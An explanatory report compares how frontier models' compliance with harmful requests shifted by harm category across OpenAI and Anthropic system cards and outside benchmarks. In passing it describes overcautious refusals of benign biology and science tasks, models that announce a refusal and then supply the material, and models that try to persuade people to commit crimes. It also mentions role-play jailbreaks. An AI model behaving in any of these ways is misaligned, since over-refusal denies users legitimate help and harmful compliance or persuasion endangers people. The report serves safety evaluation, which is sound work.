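# How Compliance with Harmful Requests Has Changed by Type of Harm in Frontier Language Models

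## What does it mean to compare compliance across types of harm?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They learn from very large collections of text and can write, explain, program and advise on almost any subject, including subjects where good advice would help someone commit a crime. Developers therefore train them to withhold some kinds of help. How much the models withhold depends on the subject. Across generations of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, it has increased for some subjects and decreased for others.

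A harm category is a group of requests that could do the same kind of damage, such as self-harm, fraud or biological weapons. Comparing refusal counts across categories requires some agreement on what counts as a refusal, whose rules define the harm, and which part of a commercial product refused.

### A question about car theft

A user who asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to steal a parked car, without trying to get around the model's training, is making a direct request. The request becomes a jailbreak if the user tries to trick the model into giving an answer it would otherwise withhold, for example by having it play a retired thief teaching his grandson the trade. The distinction matters because a model can become much harder to trick without changing how it responds to direct requests.

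Compliance means giving the harmful help, wholly or in substance. Here that would be a working procedure for a particular make of car. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate full compliance from partial compliance, in which the answer delivers a recognizable part of what the user wanted, in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models decline requests. They judge an answer only by the help it gives, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the material anyway.

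In its simplest form, a refusal is just "I can't help with that." A safe completion gives whatever help is safe and leaves out the harmful part. For the car question, it might be a general account of well-known methods, with some advice on protecting a vehicle. This example resembles one of OpenAI's own. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Under the policy in that paper, a model may discuss car thieves' tactics only as a broad overview of common knowledge. If the user announced a plan to take a neighbor's car that night, the same policy would call for a courteous refusal, even of the overview.

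Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining a request that is harmless or legitimate. For example, a model might refuse to tell a driver who is locked out of their car how a locksmith would open it, because the question resembles one about theft. A milder version is an answer padded with needless warnings or moral judgment, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats alongside outright over-refusal. Developers need to measure both errors because a model that refused everything would never comply with a harmful request but would be useless. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) pairs not_unsafe, which checks that an answer does not break OpenAI's policy, with not_overrefuse, which checks that the model complied with a benign request.

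If a developer replaces flat refusals with safe completions, the number of refusals falls even if the model gives no more harmful help than before. A lower refusal count therefore doesn't show that the model has become more permissive, because that depends on how much harmful help the new answers contain.

### Content policies, training and the safeguards outside the model

Developers write a content policy for each harm category and train the model to follow it. OpenAI also publishes a general statement of intended behavior, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec contains hard rules that users and businesses building on the model cannot override, and defaults that they can. The hard rules mostly prohibit contributing to catastrophe, physical harm and lawbreaking. The Spec partly describes intended future behavior, usually up to three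 months ahead of current models, so a released model may not follow every rule in it.

Yuan and colleagues explain how a category's policy gets into a model. Training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt together with the written policy for its category, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply rules it can no longer see. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and receives a reward for each:

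r = h × s

Here s is safety, from 0 for a severe or definite breach of the policy to 1 for full adherence, and h is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. To use invented numbers for the car question, a working theft procedure might be very helpful (h = 0.9) but a definite breach (s = 0), so it scores 0. A bare refusal is safe (s = 1) but nearly useless (h = 0.1), so it scores 0.1. A general overview with advice on protection (s = 1, h = 0.6) scores 0.6, so training pushes the model towards it.

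Earlier safety training rewarded models for correctly deciding whether to refuse, so their responses depended heavily on how innocent a request looked. Yuan and colleagues report that o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, fully answered a technically worded question about igniting pyrotechnic material but refused a blunter request for the same information.

This kind of restraint, trained into the model itself, is a model-level safeguard. A system-level safeguard sits outside the model, such as a classifier (a separate program that screens conversations for forbidden material and blocks answers) or a company rule for suspending accounts. For biological risks, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists trained refusals, automated monitors that interrupt conversations, enforcement against individual users, and security controls. Developers add some of the strictest safeguards when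 a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger protection.

Anthropic's recent releases separate the two layers unusually clearly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations must apply for it through a verification program, an arrangement known as trusted access. Two virologists can therefore ask the same trained model the same question and get different results if only one of them has approval.

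A refusal can come from either layer. When a classifier stopped a request to Fable 5, the version released in June 2026, the outcome depended on how the user reached the model. According to the system card (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's apps passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user so. Developers using the API, the interface for connecting other programs to the model, by default received a block and a stated reason. The outer layer can also refuse harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch such requests.

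### Stricter on weapons, looser on sex?

A common summary of recent years is that frontier models give less help than their predecessors with weapons-relevant biology and chemistry, write more sexual content, and write fiction more freely, while their record is uneven on self-harm, cybercrime, fraud, hate speech and extremism.

This is a claim about change within each category, so it can be true even if models still refuse most sexual requests and answer most biology questions. It is also ambiguous, because "stricter" can describe a policy that forbids more, a model that follows an unchanged policy more faithfully, or a new filter around an otherwise unchanged model. The user sees refusals in all three cases, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a developer could well tighten the filters around a model whose own training had become looser, in which case the product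 would be stricter even though the model was not.

### What a score can hide

A policy score measures how often a model's answers comply with the current policy, so it can stay high while the policy permits more. OpenAI's not_unsafe score is the share of test answers that do not break its content policy (1.000 is perfect). Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI had rewritten its policy on illicit wrongdoing by August 2025. The older version required models to refuse anything that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The newer version's test is "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. An overview of car thieves' methods would probably have breached the older policy but is acceptable under the newer one. Two models could therefore each score 0.95 under the policy of their day, even if the later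 one gave users much more information.

Conversely, a model that has not changed will score worse if its developer grades it against a stricter policy. OpenAI acknowledges a small effect of this kind in its tests of how well older models follow the Model Spec. The GPT-6 Astra card warns against comparing scores from different cards, because policies, graders and datasets all change. Categories can change too, as in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, where OpenAI merged harassment into hate and renamed violence "gore". It is therefore safer to compare models in the same table.

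Categories also differ in how clearly harmful requests can be distinguished from legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Usage policies* ban child sexual abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and there is no legitimate version of the request. Most cybersecurity questions, by contrast, are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. An engineer repairing a software flaw and a criminal exploiting it may both begin by asking how the flaw works. In July 2026, OpenAI described the cybersecurity safeguards for its GPT-5.6 model as an attempt to make malicious use at scale harder while still allowing everyday security work. Graders have the same difficulty as models. Yuan and colleagues concede that judging intent is subjective, citing a request to exploit a buffer overflow (a common programming flaw). They also concede that their classifier tends to label some arguably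 dual-use prompts as malicious.

The same change in refusal rate can therefore mean different things for different types of harm. Fewer refusals of security questions might only mean less over-refusal, whereas fewer refusals of requests for child abuse material would be a failure. For sexual content involving adults, the correct response depends largely on what the developer chooses to allow and on the user's age. OpenAI applies stricter thresholds to users it believes may be under 18, so the same model may be right to fulfill a request from one user and refuse it from another.

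Finally, a test without system-level safeguards measures the model's behavior rather than the product's. OpenAI deliberately runs its main category tests this way to check the model's underlying behavior. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI expected breaches to be rarer in actual use than in its model-only estimates, because other protections would catch some of them. This difference is particularly relevant for sexual content, because OpenAI put an additional safeguard around GPT-5.5 Instant to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users. A test of the model alone can therefore record text that the safeguard is meant to block in ChatGPT.

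A product can also become more permissive while its underlying model stays the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut back the biology blocks on Fable 5 in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A researcher who tested only the underlying model before and after the change would have found no difference.

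### System cards, academic benchmarks and campaign tests

Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. These reports are valuable because developers have the access to test a model with its outer safeguards removed, run several generations of models through the same test, and draw on real conversations. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, for example, are test sets built from difficult conversations with users, with one set for each harm category. OpenAI introduced them because its models were scoring almost perfectly on the older standard tests, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), no longer gave a useful signal of small changes.

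These tests are deliberately difficult. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The choice of prompts can also make a new model look better than earlier ones. The GPT-6 Astra card notes that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test came from attacks aimed at earlier models, so those models should be expected to score lower. More generally, the developer writes the policy, selects the conversations and supplies the automatic grader, and outsiders usually cannot rerun the test. Readers of Anthropic's cards also need to check which version of a model was tested, because some tests use the version with safeguards and others the version without. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states in each section which one it evaluated.

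Academic benchmarks test models from several developers on the same prompts, using a definition of compliance that no developer controls. Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 models and collected 3,200 responses. They took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, an existing test of refusals, and 68 from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-5.5 judged the responses. Its judgments on compliance matched those of two of the researchers on 95 of a sample of 100 responses they had coded by hand.

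Such a study can show whether a pattern extends beyond one company, and its test stays the same when a developer changes its policy. However, the core set had only ten prompts per category, so a few changed answers can move a category's rate considerably. Developers can also train on public prompts. Testing through the API does not always isolate the model, either. In some cases an outside filter blocked the request before any answer came back, and Li and colleagues had to count those cases separately.

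Campaign groups usually test the finished product. Their testers may open an ordinary account, sometimes posing as a teenager, and hold the kind of conversation they are worried about. This can catch failures that tests of the model alone would miss, such as an age check that doesn't work or a filter that stops working in a long conversation. But the samples are often small and the testers look for failures, so the results don't reliably show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Many groups also don't run the same test on an earlier version, so they can't show whether anything has changed.

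## What do OpenAI's category scores show from release to release?

When OpenAI releases a model, it usually reruns its safety tests on several older ones and publishes the scores side by side. The system cards it has issued since late 2025 make up the longest public series of scores by harm category. Over that period, the fast chat models that OpenAI calls Instant became better at withholding help with nonviolent illicit behavior, while their scores on sexual content rose, fell, recovered and slipped again. Some of these changes are much better supported than others, because several of the test sets are small and OpenAI keeps revising them.

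### What the Production Benchmarks contain

OpenAI's models scored almost perfectly on the standard tests but much lower on the Production Benchmarks that replaced them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.683 on harassment, 0.700 on nonviolent illicit behavior and 0.782 on sexual content.

OpenAI says these prompts are typically very long conversations whose earlier turns include bad answers from past models. The new model therefore often has to stop something that another model began. Other language models grade the answers, according to an October 2025 addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. OpenAI runs the tests without system-level safeguards, so the scores measure the model and not ChatGPT as a whole.

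The list of categories has also shrunk, from thirteen in the November 2025 addendum to eight in the main table by May 2026. The thirteen included personal data and two kinds of self-harm request.

### August to November 2025: every category improves

Scores rose in all thirteen categories at first, between the August version of GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5.1 Instant, which was released in November 2025. The score on hate rose from 0.740 to 0.897, on nonviolent illicit behavior from 0.700 to 0.853, and on sexual content from 0.782 to 0.917.

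The score for nonviolent illicit behavior improved with each version, and an October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.807. The sexual content score rose to 0.951 in the October version but fell partway back in GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI also reported what it called light regressions in GPT-5.1 Thinking, the slower reasoning model, whose scores fell from 0.815 to 0.747 on harassment and from 0.883 to 0.839 on hate.

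### November 2025 to May 2026: the categories separate

The next three Instant models no longer moved in one direction. OpenAI tested four generations together for its May 2026 card, with these not_unsafe scores (there was no GPT-5.4 Instant):

| Model | Violent illicit behavior | Nonviolent illicit behavior | Extremism | Hate | Self-harm | Gore | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors |
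|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.921 | 0.907 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.932 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.959 | 0.947 | 0.981 | 0.852 | 0.936 | 0.766 | 0.940 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.925 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.845 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.827 | 0.878 | 0.703 | 0.806 | 0.810 |
| Last change significant? | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

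The changes look larger when expressed as failure rates. Between GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of answers that broke the policy on nonviolent illicit behavior fell from 9.3% to 4.3%. The share nearly tripled for sexual content, from 6.8% to 19.4%, and nearly doubled for gore, from 15.6% to 29.7%. OpenAI defines gore narrowly, as graphic or gratuitously gory content, and counts violent roleplay and help with violent acts under violent illicit behavior.

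Up to this point the scores partly fit the common summary, since the model had become looser on sexual content and gore and stricter on one kind of crime. But the failure rate on sexual content involving minors also rose, from 7.6% to 19.0%. No developer would choose that change, which suggests that the looser behavior was at least partly a training fault rather than a decision to allow more.

Most of the fall in the adult sexual content score came with GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI promoted as giving fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. OpenAI knew of the fall at launch. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges regressions on sexual content compared with both previous models and points to ChatGPT's system-level safeguards as the remedy.

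### Which changes could be chance?

The last row of the table comes from an exact paired McNemar test, which OpenAI used to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with its immediate predecessor. The test is paired because both models answer the same prompts, and it counts only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed.

If the two models were equally safe, each of those prompts would be as likely to favor the older model as the newer one, like a coin toss. Suppose that n prompts changed and that k of them went in the less common direction. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided from n fair tosses:

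p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] × (1/2)^n

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n, and p cannot exceed 1. By the usual convention, a change is statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

An outsider normally can't repeat this calculation, because a card gives each model's score but not the number of prompts whose results changed. Two models could both score 0.900 while failing completely different prompts. Extremism is an exception because GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000, passing every prompt, so the prompts whose results changed must be the ones GPT-5.5 Instant failed.

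The remaining unknown is the number of prompts. The cards don't give it, but the scores allow an inference. With 53 prompts, one failure gives a score of 0.981, two give 0.962, three give 0.943, four give 0.925 and five give 0.906. Every extremism score in the May, July and August 2026 cards is either one of these or 1.000, and no smaller set would produce all of them. The fall from 1.000 to 0.943 would then be three answers. With n = 3 and k = 0:

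p = 2 × (1/2)^3 = 0.25

If the two models were equally safe, the answers to three changed prompts would still all change in the same direction a quarter of the time. The fall is therefore far from statistically significant, and OpenAI did not mark it as significant. A set of 106 prompts would also fit the scores, but the fall would then be six answers, with a p-value of 0.031. OpenAI would presumably have marked that as significant, so the set more likely had 53 prompts.

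The calculation also shows that a small set of prompts can miss sizable changes. Five changes in one direction give p = 0.0625, so a significant difference requires at least six. A model that started with a perfect score on 53 prompts would have to fall to 0.887 for the drop to be significant. The lack of a significant result for extremism is therefore weak evidence that the models behaved alike.

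For the same reason, a smaller change can be significant when a larger one is not. The hate score fell by 0.077 between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, which was not significant, while a fall of 0.051 on sexual content was. The sexual-content set must be larger. If significance requires a net change of at least six prompts, a fall of 0.051 implies that the set has more than a hundred.

OpenAI did not report a significance test for the longer comparison with GPT-5.1 Instant, which includes the rise on nonviolent illicit behavior from 0.907 to 0.957 and the full fall on sexual content. Testing many categories at once also makes false alarms more likely. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. The chance of two or more is about 6%, so it would be surprising if the results for gore and sexual content were both due to chance.

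### May to August 2026: a reversal within one model

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice before replacing it in August with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI tested all of them together for the August card:

| Model | Violent illicit behavior | Nonviolent illicit behavior | Extremism | Hate | Self-harm | Gore | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors |
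|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.888 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.957 | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.604 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| May update | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.797 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| June update | 0.967 | 0.987 | 0.943 | 0.965 | 0.937 | 0.827 | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.959 | 0.997 | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.765 | 0.914 | 0.922 |
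| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.932 | 0.865 | 0.974 | 0.966 |

The May update cut the failure rate on sexual content from 16.4% to 1.1%. Seven of the eight categories improved and the score for hate stayed at 1.000, so for one release the categories again moved together. Failures on sexual content then rose to 3.0% with the June update and 8.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI compared the August models with the June update and found significant differences for Sol on gore and sexual content. Luna also differed on gore, but its score was higher than the June update's, so it was a little stricter while Sol was looser. Models that share a product name, such as GPT-5.6, can therefore differ in how strict they are.

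Even after its decline, Sol scored higher on sexual content than the original GPT-5.5 Instant and slightly higher than GPT-5.3 Instant. Comparing only the November and May models would suggest a steady loosening, while comparing the March and August models shows a small tightening. Nonviolent illicit behavior is the only category with a largely consistent trend, rising from 0.934 to 0.997 over these releases with one trivial dip, for Luna.

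### Reasoning models, voice models and ordinary conversations

The swing in sexual content scores occurred mainly in the Instant models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, compares five generations of reasoning models, from GPT-5.1 Thinking to the first version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their scores on sexual content stayed between 0.933 and 0.948. The August model was a different version with the same name, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the August card, OpenAI also tested the models at their lowest reasoning settings, because most ChatGPT use is at those settings.

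Scores in other categories did change in the reasoning line. Hate rose from 0.808 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.982 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gore rose to 0.877 with GPT-5.2 Thinking, then fell with each later release, to 0.708 with Sol. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored 0.600 and 0.585. These gore scores are consistent with a set of 65 prompts. If that is the size, Sol failed six more prompts than GPT-5.5, the smallest difference that could be statistically significant, and the smaller models failed seven or eight more than Sol. OpenAI said gore was the only category in which the GPT-5.6 series did not perform similarly to its predecessors.

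If the summary "looser on sex" rested on the reasoning models alone, it would have no support. "Looser on gore" would describe them better.

Scores for OpenAI's 2026 voice models, the GPT-Live series, rose together in the listed categories, which differs from the other patterns. A newer model can therefore become more restrained in one category without becoming less restrained in another.

All of these scores come from difficult prompts. OpenAI has also begun to estimate how often a new model would break its policies in ordinary use. It piloted the method in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and developed it further for GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow this use of their data, and replaced the last answer in each with a new one from GPT-5.6 Sol. An automatic labeler then checked the new answers for forbidden content. OpenAI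 ran the same simulation with GPT-5.5 so that any distortion in the method would affect both models.

OpenAI found about the same overall rate of violations for the two models, but forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. On the difficult prompts, Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content, at 0.948 against 0.944.

Both results can be true, because a model can improve on the cases that its predecessors handled badly and still develop new failures elsewhere. A simulation of ordinary conversations is more likely to include the new failures. However, the evidence for this increase is modest. OpenAI used a looser significance level of 0.1 and made no correction for testing several categories. When it checked the simulation against real GPT-5.5 traffic, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare violations.

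The forecasts also can't yet serve as a second series for comparing releases. In March, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 answers. The July estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000. OpenAI changed its method so much between the two estimates that it could not fairly check even its forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the apparent fivefold improvement may come largely from the new method.

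### The same model, a different score

The Production Benchmarks have the same weakness. Each card gives fresh scores for older models, and these often differ greatly from the ones that OpenAI published before:

| Model and category | November 2025 card | March 2026 card | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.853 | 0.656 | 0.907 | – |
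| GPT-5.3 Instant, hate | – | 0.868 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, extremism | – | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, gore | – | 0.781 | 0.867 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, sexual content | – | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

Some of this may reflect changes in the models, because OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the one it launched. Most of it probably comes from new prompts, policies and graders. GPT-5.5 Instant went from 0.827 on hate in May to 1.000 in August, even though the August card lists the model's two updates separately. The published scores do not show whether the policy became looser, the prompts easier or the grader more lenient.

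Comparing models within one card is safer, but the choice of test can still change the size of a difference or even its direction. In the March card, the score for nonviolent illicit behavior rose sharply, from 0.656 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.921 for GPT-5.3 Instant. In the May card, the same two models scored 0.907 and 0.927. Between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, the gore score fell from 0.852 to 0.781 in the March card but rose from 0.766 to 0.867 in the May card.

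Hate is another case. In March, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.091 below GPT-5.1 Instant, but the gap was only 0.019 after OpenAI merged harassment into the category in May. GPT-5.5 Instant later scored below GPT-5.3 Instant on hate, at 0.827 compared with 0.904, but by August both scored 1.000. The May card therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become looser on hate speech.

The fall in the sexual content score is much more consistent from card to card. From GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant, the score fell by 0.064 in the March card and 0.075 in the May card. From GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, it fell by 0.051 in the May card and 0.052 in the August card. The gore score also fell between those last two models, by 0.164 in May and 0.208 in August. The test sets may share many prompts, so these are not independent experiments, but the falls remained after revisions that erased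 the apparent change on hate. The spring 2026 loosening on sexual content and gore is therefore the best-supported divergence in the series, although an update soon reversed most of it.

### GPT-6 and the limits of a perfect score

OpenAI changed the measure again with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It now reports a "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words. Covering actions matters more as models begin to send messages or make purchases for users, because a model can take a harmful action and then give a harmless reply.

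OpenAI found that Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later that month, performed much like their GPT-5.6 counterparts. GPT-6 Sol scored lower on extremism and GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors, but neither change was significant. On this evidence, the GPT-6 models were not clearly more compliant with harmful requests in any category. OpenAI has since published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out in November.

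OpenAI also reports that all three GPT-6 models handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and were more helpful on legitimate ones. It is less confident about Luna, and notes that some of that model's higher scores against jailbreaks may come from a broader tendency to refuse.

The jailbreak scores changed far more than the scores on difficult conversations. On a fixed set of attacks seeking help with severe violence, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld unsafe help in 48.3% of cases and Astra in 98.3%. The comparison exaggerates the gain because the attacks targeted earlier models. The scores also measure how hard a model is to trick, not how it answers direct requests.

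In the March 2026 card, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant the same biology score, 1.000. Because that is the highest possible score, the test can show a model becoming looser but not stricter. If GPT-5.3 Instant had begun to refuse many more questions about viruses, including harmless ones, it would still have scored 1.000. By May, the category was missing from the main table.

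OpenAI's separate biology test can show some change between releases. It divides prompts into severe, dual-use and benign, and scores the benign ones for over-refusal. On severe prompts, the model-only safety score rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra. The old biology row could not have shown this tightening.

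## Do other developers and outside tests show the same pattern?

In spring 2026, OpenAI's fast chat models became less strict on sexual content and gore and stricter on nonviolent crime. An update later reversed most of that loosening. Finding out whether frontier models in general changed this way would require running the same test on successive models from other developers, with a score for each harm category. Very little published evidence meets that standard. Anthropic's system cards come closest. Outside researchers have also compared generations of models from several developers, but on narrower questions.

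### Anthropic's one main score

For its September 2026 card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested the models on single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the filters and monitoring that it adds in production. The harmless response rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that did not facilitate the harm. Anthropic measured the over-refusal rate on benign prompts in the same areas. It tested most models twice through the API, once with no added instructions and once with the system prompt of its Claude app, the instructions it places before every conversation.

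| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, Claude app | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

Through the API, the failure rate rose from 3.1% for Fable 5 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1. The margins of error are below one percentage point, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. In one case, it declined to give a dose for injection but described how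 to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counted many such answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use. Some of the additional failures may be advice that a drug charity would also give.

Three weeks later, in its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic again reported a slightly lower rate than for Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances. OpenAI's score for nonviolent illicit behavior, which presumably covers drug requests, had risen over the preceding months, so the two companies seem to have moved in opposite directions on drugs.

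The app's system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures from 5.3% to about 0.5%. Outside researchers usually work through the API, so they tend to test the model without that prompt.

Anthropic also has another Claude model play a user who gradually steers a conversation towards harm. It publishes results for each area of harm, but it grades each area with a separate rubric and warns against comparing scores across areas. The results can show that Claude got worse at handling surveillance requests, but not that it is stricter on surveillance than on biological weapons. Surveillance was the only area in which Anthropic reported a decline both from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1 also did worse than its predecessor on biological weapons and violent extremism, while Opus 5.5 did worse on influence operations but better on biological weapons.

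On child safety, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single requests through the API. It behaved appropriately in 84% of longer conversations, compared with 89% for Mythos 5, a difference within the margin of error. Claude therefore shows no clear drop like the spring drop in OpenAI's scores on sexual content involving minors. The card has no separate single-request score for adult sexual content, where OpenAI's loosening is best documented.

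Anthropic's results do not form a continuous series like OpenAI's because Anthropic changes its tests. Routine updates change older models' scores from one system card to the next, and larger revisions make earlier and later results hard to compare. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced new, harder safeguard tests with Opus 4.6. In September, it replaced its influence operations test with one that uses 16 scenarios and produces ten conversations from each, and began to count partial help as harmful.

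Verbal comparisons are the main link between the cards. In June, Anthropic described Fable 5 as similar to earlier models, with some regressions on suicide and self-harm. In July, it described Opus 5 as in line with Opus 4.8 in longer conversations. The November card for Fable 5.2, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), still has a section on safeguards and harmlessness.

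A released model can refuse far more often than the same model tested without its production safeguards. Without those safeguards, Fable 5 refused almost none of Anthropic's benign prompts. But the testing company Vals AI reported that the released product refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's June 2026 article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In another test, Agents' Last Exam, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. Constantin reported that Anthropic's August change then reduced the biology blocks by about 85%.

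### Why near-perfect scores hide differences

Anthropic probably needed harder tests because its models had almost stopped failing the old ones. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, his review of that model's card, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's test of plainly harmful requests saturated because the score had reached 99.78%.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, using results from 81 models, also lists HarmBench as saturated. HarmBench is a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. The results come from a leaderboard that uses the plain requests. The original benchmark was harder to pass because it wrapped them in 16 attack methods.

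The lab analyzes the results with a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing, which also helps to explain what saturation does. The probability that a model passes a prompt is:

p = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's overall tendency to pass and z is the prompt's difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud prompts have a difficulty of −1 and extremism prompts a difficulty of +1. A model with θ = 0 passes 73% of the fraud prompts and 27% of the extremism prompts, a gap of 46 percentage points. A model with θ = 6 passes 99.9% and 99.3%. The difference in difficulty is the same, but the gap in pass rates is now less than one point. With 50 prompts in each category, the second model would score 100% in both about two times out of three, and a reader would conclude that it treated fraud and extremism alike.

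A Rasch model also gives each language model a single strictness score, θ, so it can't represent one that grew stricter on fraud and looser on extremism. It still fits HarmBench well, ranking a pass above a failure 92% of the time on results that the lab held back from the fitting. Most of the variation on this benchmark therefore seems to come from general strictness and from prompts that are hard for every model. The fit could miss category shifts among the newest models, because their few remaining failures have little effect on it.

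Any combined score has a similar weakness, because it can stay level while a model complies with more harmful requests in one category and fewer in another. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that merges four public evaluations with a new adversarial test. The index gives models credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, which makes it useful for choosing a model.

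### Persuasion on extreme topics

A test that models still fail can show differences between developers much more clearly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeats a test that the research organization FAR.AI first published in August 2025. The model receives an instruction to persuade someone of a statement, then a message in which that person explains their view. The topics range from harmless ones, such as whether cake is better than pie, to terrorist recruitment. The test measures whether the model tries to persuade, not whether its argument would work.

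FAR.AI designed the test to measure whether models will try to persuade people to commit crimes, which the usual tests don't cover. Frontier models refused nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily tried to talk someone else into committing it. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

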